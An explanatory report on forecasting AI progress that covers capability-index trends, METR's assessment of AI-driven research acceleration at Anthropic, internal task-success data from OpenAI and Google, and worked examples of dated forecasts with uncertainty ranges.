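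Claude Fable 5.2 is a similar test case. Its score of 174 in November raised the frontier's rate of progress since June from 16 ECI points a year to 27. Adding it to the 13 records set by reasoning models since September 2024 raises the fitted slope only from 14.2 points a year to 15.6. The contract-checking team, which needs another 21 points on the logistic curve, would shorten its estimated wait from about 18 months to about 16. If the team used the rate since June, this one model would cut the estimate to nine months.

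## What drives the rate, and whether AI is now raising it

A fitted slope shows how fast scores have risen but not why, so it can't show how long the rise will last. The contract team's estimated wait of about 16 months assumes that whatever has improved the models since 2024 will keep improving them at the same rate. Growing chip budgets might sustain that rate for a while. Other causes are one-off changes, such as moving compute from one stage of training to another, which produce no further gains once they are complete.

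### Compute, methods and labour

Developers can improve a model by spending more compute on training or by finding methods that get more out of the same compute. A method that reaches the old result with half the compute is a compute multiplier of two. Researchers combine the two inputs into one quantity:

effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

With training compute growing fivefold a year and the supply of AI chips only about 2.5-fold, the largest training runs' share of those chips would double every year, which can't continue for long.

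Progress in methods also depends partly on compute, because some methods help more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example using mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. This design might help as much as multiplying compute by 1.1 in a small training run, and by four in a run 100,000 times larger. If training compute stopped growing, some of the apparent progress in methods would therefore stop too.

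Developing methods also takes researchers, who think of ideas, write code and run experiments. The experiments use R&D compute, which is separate from the compute for a model's final training run. AI can raise the rate of progress by doing part of the researchers' work.

### Must the gains from reinforcement learning fade?

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before any reinforcement learning. A model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning and therefore helps separate the effects of the two stages. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference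 in scores came from reinforcement learning.

This suggests an argument that the recent rate can't last:

1. Much of the progress since 2024 came from expanding reinforcement learning.
2. It began with a small share of training compute, so developers could expand it much faster than they expanded training as a whole.
3. Its share can't exceed 100%.
4. Once the share is large, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total training compute.
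5. The gains depend on percentage growth in that compute, so they will then slow down.

Suppose total training compute grows fivefold a year, and reinforcement learning's share of it rises from 2% to 50% in two years. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 25-fold a year. After that, it can grow only about fivefold a year, apart from one last doubling if its share rises to 100%. If every tenfold increase in this compute adds the same number of points, the yearly gain from reinforcement learning halves. Some gain continues because total compute is still growing.

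The fourth premise may already hold. dprkay (2026) guesses in *dprkay's Shortform* that the share is now very high and may be impossible to double again. But progress at the frontier did not slow in 2026. The argument shows only that one source of progress should weaken. A forecast of slower progress overall also assumes that no other source will replace it.

Pretraining progress at OpenAI seems to have sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the company's figures for 13 models on a fixed set of its own code in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

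That speed-up could also be temporary. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied its backlog of ideas to compute it had not been able to use well. If so, help from AI isn't needed to explain the fast decline, which would end when the backlog runs out. Nine months at the new rate equals about five years at the old one, which is a lot for a two-year backlog, though the failed attempts would also have lowered the old rate.

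### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Public scores rarely show which input has changed. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined internal evidence at Anthropic to see whether progress there had sped up and how much of the change AI had caused. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models.

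METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index. The table uses Bot Mutiny's summary to compare the AECI's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Recent rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
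| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

By the main estimate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier rate. The estimate's interval excludes no speed-up, but only if METR chose the right analysis. The range of estimates across analyses is a better guide to the uncertainty, and at the low end of that range Anthropic had barely sped up.

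METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

According to dprkay, METR's chart shows Anthropic's index, the AECI, recently rising by about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15 points a year. The contract team shouldn't use 29 in a forecast based on Epoch AI's index, because the two indices contain different tests. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's has more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps using tools, while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch AI's.

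METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers move faster. The redacted material included estimates of progress in methods and details of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment much more for causes than for scores.

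The redacted evidence is probably no weaker than the public evidence. Brinsa reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The central estimate in its private report was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

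### A jump with Mythos or a steeper line

Anthropic's scores rose sharply with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If this was a one-time jump, progress should have returned to its old rate since then.

METR rejected a jump alone as an explanation. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump fits quite well if the slope also rises, to 1.63 times its level before Mythos. Because researchers would need time to benefit from a new model, dprkay also tried starting the steeper slope ten weeks after Mythos, which changed the ratio only to 1.69.

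If the earlier rate was 15 points a year, the three readings imply the following gains over the next year.

| Reading | Gain over the next year |
|---|---|
| A jump, then the old rate | 15 points |
| A jump and a slope 1.63 times as steep | About 24 points |
| No jump and a slope 1.9 times as steep | About 29 points |

For a planner, the biggest difference is between the first reading and the other two. Unreleased models are the main evidence for deciding between them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue for a one-time jump at Mythos with the rate otherwise unchanged. But the later internal models continue to improve faster than the old trend, which rules this out. Mowshowitz reports that adding the newest ones raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

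The chart has fewer independent observations than points. Two of the internal models share dates with public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. dprkay thinks the models in each pair are versions of the same pretrained model. The two internal models confirm the level Anthropic had reached but add little evidence about the slope.

The measured rate also depends on how models are dated. METR could plot an unreleased model at the date when most Anthropic employees got access to it, but this is fair only if released models are dated the same way. Using public release dates for old models and internal dates for new ones would place the latest points too early and make the line too steep. If a year's growth appeared to take 11 months, the measured rate would be about 9% too high.

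METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This makes the Mythos jump harder to explain, since a new class of larger models would normally use much more compute. dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview may have been on the long-run compute trend while Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were well below it. If so, the jump would partly reflect a gap between two product lines. Outsiders can't test this without the redacted compute figures.

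dprkay's own view is that Anthropic's rate has now about doubled, but that it was closer to 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026. A jump and a real acceleration are compatible, and the evidence from the internal models makes both more likely than a jump alone.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Its main estimate is that the rate is now 1.9 times its old level. AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its old level. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also arrive at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR thinks other factors influenced the speed-up in late 2025, so AI's share would have been smaller then.

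An alternative explanation is that Anthropic benefited from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. A comment about the METR assessment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* compares the two companies' public scores. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not change that year but roughly doubled in late 2025. If each company sped up once, the frontier did not speed up twice, and nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI agents doing research.

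This fits the smaller figure METR got when it included all developers, and it is a serious objection to inferring the cause from the timing. METR's answer depends on redacted evidence. More scores could help distinguish the two explanations. A late expansion of reinforcement learning should produce a new steady rate, as it did at OpenAI, and then fade, but if better models are speeding up research, the rate should keep rising as they improve.

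Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the acceleration but argues that less than half of it is due to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but researchers also need compute for experiments, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses this relationship:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

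If labour and R&D compute grow by the same factor, labour contributes 55% of the combined effect, measured in logarithms. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion. Separating labour from compute matters for forecasts, even if AI caused the extra spending on experiments, because the company can't keep adding R&D compute unless it can get the chips.

Hiring may have helped too, but the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's assessment disagree about the cause. By dprkay's count, two of them named hiring among the biggest factors. Another preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, disclosing only that it did not involve AI.

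### Cotra's route from twofold to tenfold

If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers' labour by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, estimates this speed-up in three steps and arrives at about ten times.

1. AI raises overall progress by improving methods, while training compute grows at its old rate. Cotra estimates that methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. To allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, she widens this to a range of 2 to 3.
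2. Researchers' labour and R&D compute matter equally for finding methods, and AI speeds up only the labour. The rate of improvement then depends on the square root of labour, so doubling it takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much.
3. Easy ideas run out sooner when progress is faster. Hiring does not speed up to match, so AI has to provide more and more help to maintain the new rate. Cotra therefore raises the estimate from between four and nine to about ten.

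To illustrate the first step, suppose effective compute used to grow by one unit a year on a logarithmic scale, with half a unit from training compute and half from methods. If growth doubles to two units a year and training compute still contributes half a unit, methods must contribute one and a half, three times as much as before. The step also assumes that AECI points rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If they don't, doubled growth in the index does not mean doubled growth in effective compute.

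The table shows how the result changes when one assumption changes at a time. It leaves out the third step.

| Assumptions | Methods must improve | Researchers' labour must speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress doubled; methods provided half of past growth; labour and R&D compute matter equally; R&D compute grows as before | 3 times as fast | 9 times |
| Methods provided two-thirds of past growth | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
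| AI raised overall progress by 1.7, as METR's 80% implies | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| AI raised overall progress by 1.4 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| Labour has Tadepalli's weight of 0.55 | 3 times | 7.4 times |
| R&D compute speeds up by the same factor as labour | 3 times | 3 times |

The assumption about R&D compute changes the answer most. If researchers could run enough extra experiments to keep up with their extra ideas, they would need to work only three times as fast. If overall progress also sped up by a factor of only 1.4, working 1.8 times as fast would be enough.

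The third step has the opposite effect. Suppose the labour needed to sustain the old rate doubled every year and hiring kept up. If methods improved twice as fast, the labour needed would double every six months. Hiring would still supply only one doubling a year, so AI would have to supply the other. If the required speed-up were four at the start, it would rise to 5.7 after six months and eight after a year. It would not rise if ideas did not get harder to find, or if hiring sped up enough.

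Cotra compares tenfold labour to experiencing ten days for each day that passes outside, with thinking, reading and meetings all sped up, which is different from giving every researcher nine assistants. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold speed-up as one where a company would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to lose them and have every employee work four hours in each hour. Redwood considered even that much speed-up from the models of that time very unlikely.

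Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times with internal models. This matches her estimate but supports it only weakly, because people are poor judges of their own speed-up. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

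Estimating AI's effect from output figures also requires strong assumptions. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculated that the increase still implied a more than twofold speed-up from coding agents alone, if the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

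An experiment can avoid some of these problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The two models were released about four months apart, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger. The study is also a pilot on one well-defined task, and a researcher who finishes such tasks 1.8 times as fast may still take as long as before to decide which experiments to run.

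## How benchmark gains compare with gains in real work

METR's pilot gave its participants a clear goal and measured success automatically, by how fast a script ran. Much ordinary work has no clear goal or automatic measure of success. A manager may not know what she wants until she sees a draft, a colleague may be the only one who knows the facts a task depends on, and someone has to check the result before anyone uses it.

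The time needed to check an agent's work can determine whether the agent is worth using. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours and an agent completes 46% of such tasks correctly. If writing the request and checking the result take half an hour, she spends an average of 2.1 hours per task, including redoing the failures. If they take an hour and 45 minutes, the average is 3.4 hours, and she would be faster working alone. The agent would score 46% on a benchmark in both cases, because a program checks the results.

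Reviewing a model's work takes effort even in mathematics. OpenAI released results from an internal model on 6 October 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

Results also depend on the kind of work. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reported that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success, although price should roughly track an engineer's hours. METR also points out that benchmark developers mostly choose tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. Such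 tasks are good for tracking progress, but they are not a random sample of the work people do in their jobs.

### OpenAI's records of delegated work

AI companies can study real work directly because their own researchers give tasks to agents all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) describes how the company studies this work.

1. An AI agent acts as a classifier, judging whether each task that a researcher delegated succeeded.
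2. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need.
3. It leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain, and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.
4. It records whether a person had to intervene.

OpenAI's task lengths are all estimates, unlike METR's. The interventions matter because, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band had involved at least one. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. This goal allows for frequent interventions.

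On 18 November OpenAI published a second report with the same title, subtitled "The jagged frontier". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the report's estimates of how often agents finished a task without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

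OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison and cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. This could bias the trend in either direction. Researchers who learn which tasks suit an agent will raise the success rate even if the model hasn't improved, while researchers who trust agents more may lower the rate by giving them harder tasks of the same length.

Task length also seems to matter less than task type. In October, doubling a task's length lowered the success rate by about 11 percentage points. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the second figure as agents failing 75% of the time, which goes too far because some of the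 remaining tasks may have succeeded with help.

An agent that needs help can still be valuable. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount. Anyone willing to do that must believe that agents let each remaining person get at least two-thirds more done, enough to match the full team without agents. The question was hypothetical, though, and in interviews researchers also complained about agents' research judgment and about "AI slop".

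Anthropic's index measures the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It can't show whether Anthropic's agents are better than OpenAI's, because OpenAI measures success on the tasks that researchers chose to delegate.

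### Google's evidence

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published with the model a month earlier, concludes that there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI is automating some components of the work, but people remain involved. The conclusion could be true even if agents had become much better at individual tasks, because the slowest step limits the whole process.

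Google also released a model card for Argon, a short document on how it designed and tested the model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists it as updated on 13 October. Naam uses the card as his source for how well AI handles real tasks inside Google, and his calculations imply an 80% horizon of about nine minutes.

*Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) reported complaints that Gemini 4 did worse in real use than its scores suggested. Google disagreed. Complaints in a model's first days are weak evidence, but Google's internal figures would lead one to expect this kind of problem.

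### Naam's comparison

Ramez Naam is a futurist and novelist who predicted the fall in solar and battery prices early. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, had already argued as a sceptic about recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI will speed up its own development. His November essay makes a narrower argument:

1. Forecasters extend benchmark results to predict how long a task AI can do on its own.
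2. OpenAI and Google now have data on real tasks inside their companies.
3. At 80% success, the real tasks are dozens of times shorter than the benchmark figures.
4. The gap is growing.
5. Forecasts that extend the benchmark trend therefore overstate both what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

METR's old task suite was unreliable above 16 hours, and METR published its new one only the day before Naam's essay, so he estimated his benchmark figures by converting models' ECI scores into METR task lengths. An analyst can do this by fitting a line to the models that have both scores, then using it to estimate a task length for any other model with an ECI score. When the ECI launched, five points corresponded to about one doubling of task length.

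| Benchmark figure | Compared with OpenAI's internal horizon | Compared with Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from the ECI, matched to the company's model | 33 times as long | 41 times |
| The original AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of very fast progress | 111 times | 114 times |
| Converted from the ECI, for the frontier on 1 September | 133 times | 177 times |

The last row corresponds to 26.7 hours, and dividing that by the two ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If the first row uses the same internal figures, its benchmark horizons are between six and seven hours.

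The figure of 12 minutes is compatible with agents finishing almost half of two-to-four-hour tasks, because an 80% success rate is a demanding standard. METR estimates its horizons with a logistic curve, and the same kind of curve can be drawn through OpenAI's two October results by placing each band at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours). It crosses 50% at 2 hours 13 minutes and 80% at 16 minutes, close to Naam's figure. The 80% result is a long extrapolation from tasks of more than two hours, and two points are too few to test how well the curve fits.

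### Objections to the comparison

Naam's essay discusses three objections: that the ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other labs, and that some of the tasks may be impossible.

The ECI objection has some merit. The conversion extrapolates beyond most of its data, and as Lewis argues, nobody knows whether the ECI's units are equal. But a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or roughly 25 ECI points, far more than the error in any frontier model's score. METR's November results allow a check that doesn't use the ECI. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about 40 hours, so its 80% horizon is about 7.3 hours if its success rate falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's did. That agrees well with the matched figures in the first row. It also suggests that 26.7 hours is too high for the September frontier, so the ratios of 133 and 177 probably exaggerate the gap between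 benchmarks and work.

Differences between laboratories are harder to assess because Anthropic has not published comparable data, which Naam calls on it to do. If Anthropic is ahead, that would help explain its faster progress on its own index, but not why OpenAI's models do so much worse on OpenAI's tasks than on METR's. Using benchmark figures for each company's own models largely avoids the problem.

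The two kinds of hours may also differ. METR's times are for someone new to the work. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the code, one of OpenAI's hours could equal several of METR's. If a newcomer takes three times as long, for example, a 33-fold gap would shrink to 11-fold. OpenAI says only that it used the estimated time "a human would take", so the size of this correction is unknown.

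### Is the gap in the level or the growth rate?

Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October. OpenAI's figures for March and October allow a similar comparison over seven months, using the same two-point curve for each month.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
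| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The horizon grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend at an 80% success rate, as Naam says, but at a 50% success rate its doubling time is not very far from METR's 3.6 months. Which side of the argument the figures support therefore depends on the success rate used.

Impossible tasks could explain much of the difference. Researchers sometimes ask for things that no one could deliver, such as a fix for a bug that isn't in the code. If a fifth of requests were like this, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time, and its 80% horizon would hardly reflect its ability. The next table shows the 80% horizon after removing an assumed share of impossible tasks from both months, at every task length. The last column compares it with the rough estimate of 7.3 hours for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks.

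| Impossible tasks | 80% horizon in October | Doubling time since March | Benchmark horizon is longer by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 minutes | 19 months | 27 times |
| 10% | 26 minutes | 9 months | 17 times |
| 20% | 44 minutes | 6 months | 10 times |
| 30% | 78 minutes | 4 months | 6 times |

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of the tasks is impossible. The success rate on monitoring training runs means that at most 21% of those tasks are impossible, but the share could be higher for other types of task. The table shows that if the share were 30%, the large gap in level that Naam claims would remain, but growth would be close to the benchmark trend instead of slow.

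The success rates can also be compared directly, without fitting a curve. In October, agents finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, compared with 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. They did better on tasks twice as long, so at those success rates the horizon more than doubled in seven months. Changes in what researchers delegate could explain some of this gain, and the data cover only one company over a short period. Still, the gain is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents are improving only on benchmarks.

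If time horizons on real work are shorter than on benchmarks by a constant factor of 10 to 27, and both double every 3.6 months, real work reaches each horizon about 12 to 17 months later. If horizons on real work also grow more slowly, the delay keeps getting longer.

### Tasks that need judgment

Most of the tasks OpenAI delegates still have an outcome that someone can recognise as a success. For research, it matters more whether models can decide what is worth doing, and METR's November update included tasks meant to test this. One task was to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored, and another was to score philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

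METR nevertheless describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. The two findings seem to conflict, but perhaps an evaluation can meet METR's bar for competent work without being one that its staff would choose to run. Either way, performance is low but rising, much as in OpenAI's data, and there is no scale for measuring how fast. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. An expert has to judge each answer, and experts may disagree.

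OpenAI's researchers describe a similar change. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that came up in the interviews, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than AI. Up to August, though, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote at OpenAI, and people still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

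### More activity than output

Measures of activity have risen faster than measures of success. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day at list prices. By October, the median was $2,400 and the 90th percentile was $23,000. EconoTimes notes that more expensive models and changes in how agents work could explain part of the increase. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person than ever in August, but they had more computing power.

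Software offers a better test, because customers can use a release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) adds that downloads did not rise to match.

A bottleneck could produce numbers like these. Suppose coding takes 36% of the work behind a release, and the rest is deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to users. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, the team can make 30% more releases. Even instant coding would increase releases by only 56%. This is a simplification, since some of the extra code may be wasted or may improve existing products without producing a new release. But a benchmark that measures only coding would show almost all of the 2.8-fold speedup without showing how much the other work limits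 releases.

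## From a measured rate to a dated forecast

A measured rate describes past progress, so forecasting with it also requires a starting level, a date and a judgment about whether the rate will last. The steps are the same whether the forecast is of a time horizon, an index score or a success rate on a company's own contracts.

1. Choose the measure, including its version. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% when METR changed its tasks in January, so a forecast of the time horizon should name a task suite or accept whichever one METR is using on the day.
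2. Take the starting level from the newest reliable measurement, along with its interval.
3. Choose a rate, and a second one that a sensible critic might prefer.
4. Estimate the chance that the rate will change before the forecast falls due.
5. State a range, the probability that the outcome will fall inside it, and the date for checking.

For example, a forecast could start from METR's April 2026 estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It could use both the recent doubling time of 3.6 months and the long-run one of seven months.

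Over twelve months, the faster rate gives 3.3 doublings and a horizon of about 160 hours. The slower rate gives 1.7 doublings and about 52 hours. Combining the lowest starting level with the slower rate gives about 28 hours, and the highest with the faster rate gives about 555 hours. The forecasts therefore range from less than a working week to more than three months of work.

The full range is probably too wide, because it requires both errors to be at their extremes at once. If the errors are independent, their combined size in doublings is the square root of the sum of their squares. At the rate halfway between the two, the horizon doubles every 4.8 months and reaches 92 hours after a year. Error in the starting level could raise that by 1.78 doublings, and error in the rate by 0.81. Together they add √(1.78² + 0.81²) = 1.96 doublings, instead of 2.59, so the top of the range is about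 360 hours. The same calculation puts the bottom at about 40 hours. This treats the two doubling times as the ends of a 95% interval, which is a guess. The errors may also be linked, because if a lucky result makes the newest model look too good, a line fitted through that model will be too steep.

Step four requires a judgment about how often trends break. Since early 2023, the frontier's trend has clearly changed once, with the arrival of reasoning models, which suggests very roughly a one-in-four chance of a change in any year. Suppose a forecaster gives a 75% chance that the doubling time stays at 3.6 months all year, a 15% chance that it returns to seven months halfway through the year, and a 10% chance that it shortens to 2.4 months at that point. The forecasts are then about 160, 92 and 290 hours, respectively. The most likely result is still 160 hours, but the forecaster can now also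 state the chance of a much lower or higher one.

The forecast could then be about the longest 50% horizon METR has reported for any released model by 30 April 2027. September's GPT-6 Astra allows an early check of the two rates. Five months after Mythos Preview, the faster rate gives a horizon of 42 hours and the slower one 26 hours. METR estimated GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about 40 hours. This supports the faster rate, but less than an independent result would, because METR's estimate of that rate already includes GPT-6 Astra.

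### Which error matters more

On a logarithmic scale, an error in the starting level stays the same size, while an error in the rate grows with every month.

| | After 3 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | 29 hours | 160 hours | 1,630 hours |
| 16 hours, doubling every 7 months | 22 hours | 52 hours | 170 hours |
| Lowest and highest combinations | 11 to 98 hours | 28 to 555 hours | 92 to 5,590 hours |
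| Spread from the starting level alone | 6.5-fold | 6.5-fold | 6.5-fold |
| Spread from the rate alone | 1.3-fold | 3.1-fold | 9.4-fold |

For a forecast three months ahead, the choice of rate hardly matters, and a better measurement of today's model would improve the forecast most. At about 20 months, the uncertainty in the rate equals the uncertainty in that measurement. At two years the rate matters more, and the central forecasts range from a month's work to most of a year's.

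Plans often need a date instead of a level. Solving the doubling formula for time gives t = T · log₂(target / x₀), where t is the time until the target is reached, T is the doubling time, and x₀ is the starting level. A 100-hour horizon is 9.5 months away at the faster rate and 18.5 months away at the slower one. Including the extreme starting levels widens the range to between 3 and 25 months.

These ranges still leave out uncertainty about the measure itself. Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of task length were not equally hard for models, so the next tenfold increase could take more or less progress than the last.

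### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

Around the end of 2024, 421 people predicted in an AI Digest survey where AI would stand a year later. Most of those with experience in AI had worked in it for five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the survey's median predictions with what happened.

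| Measure | Level at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human baseline 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
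| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was too high only on SWE-bench Verified. To score 88% on it, models would have had to pass some of the flawed problems that OpenAI later found. Epoch AI had doubted that flaws explained the shortfall, because earlier analyses put the benchmark's error rate at 5 to 10%.

The revenue forecast was too low for two reasons, each of which accounts for about half of the error. First, the survey gave a starting level of $4.7 billion, which relied on an August figure for OpenAI, but the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Second, the median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4, but it grew by a factor of 4.8.

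### Cotra's two forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in that survey, although she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark. On 14 January 2026 she published new forecasts in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. They included medians, percentiles and a deadline of midnight Pacific time on 31 December.

The longest time horizon was then 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, and at that rate the longest would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this estimate to 24 hours because the recent trend might be faster. She gave a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

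By November, with six weeks to go, GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of 40 hours had reached the top of her range. Her main error was to underestimate the rate of growth. Her median assumed 2.3 doublings from Opus 4.5, and there had already been three, though METR's change of tasks may account for part of the difference. Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index was also too low. She got 169 by extending the existing rate of 15.5 points a year, but the record had reached that by 23 October and was 174 in November.

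Cotra had noticed the problem by March. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, she pointed to Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, it had solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Her new guess for the horizon at the end of the year was over 100 hours.

That guess implies a doubling about every 3.5 months, almost exactly the rate METR later reported, but it may still prove a little high. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours, a model released at the end of December would reach about 80 hours. If the guess is too high, the most likely reason is its starting level of 12 hours, which had an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

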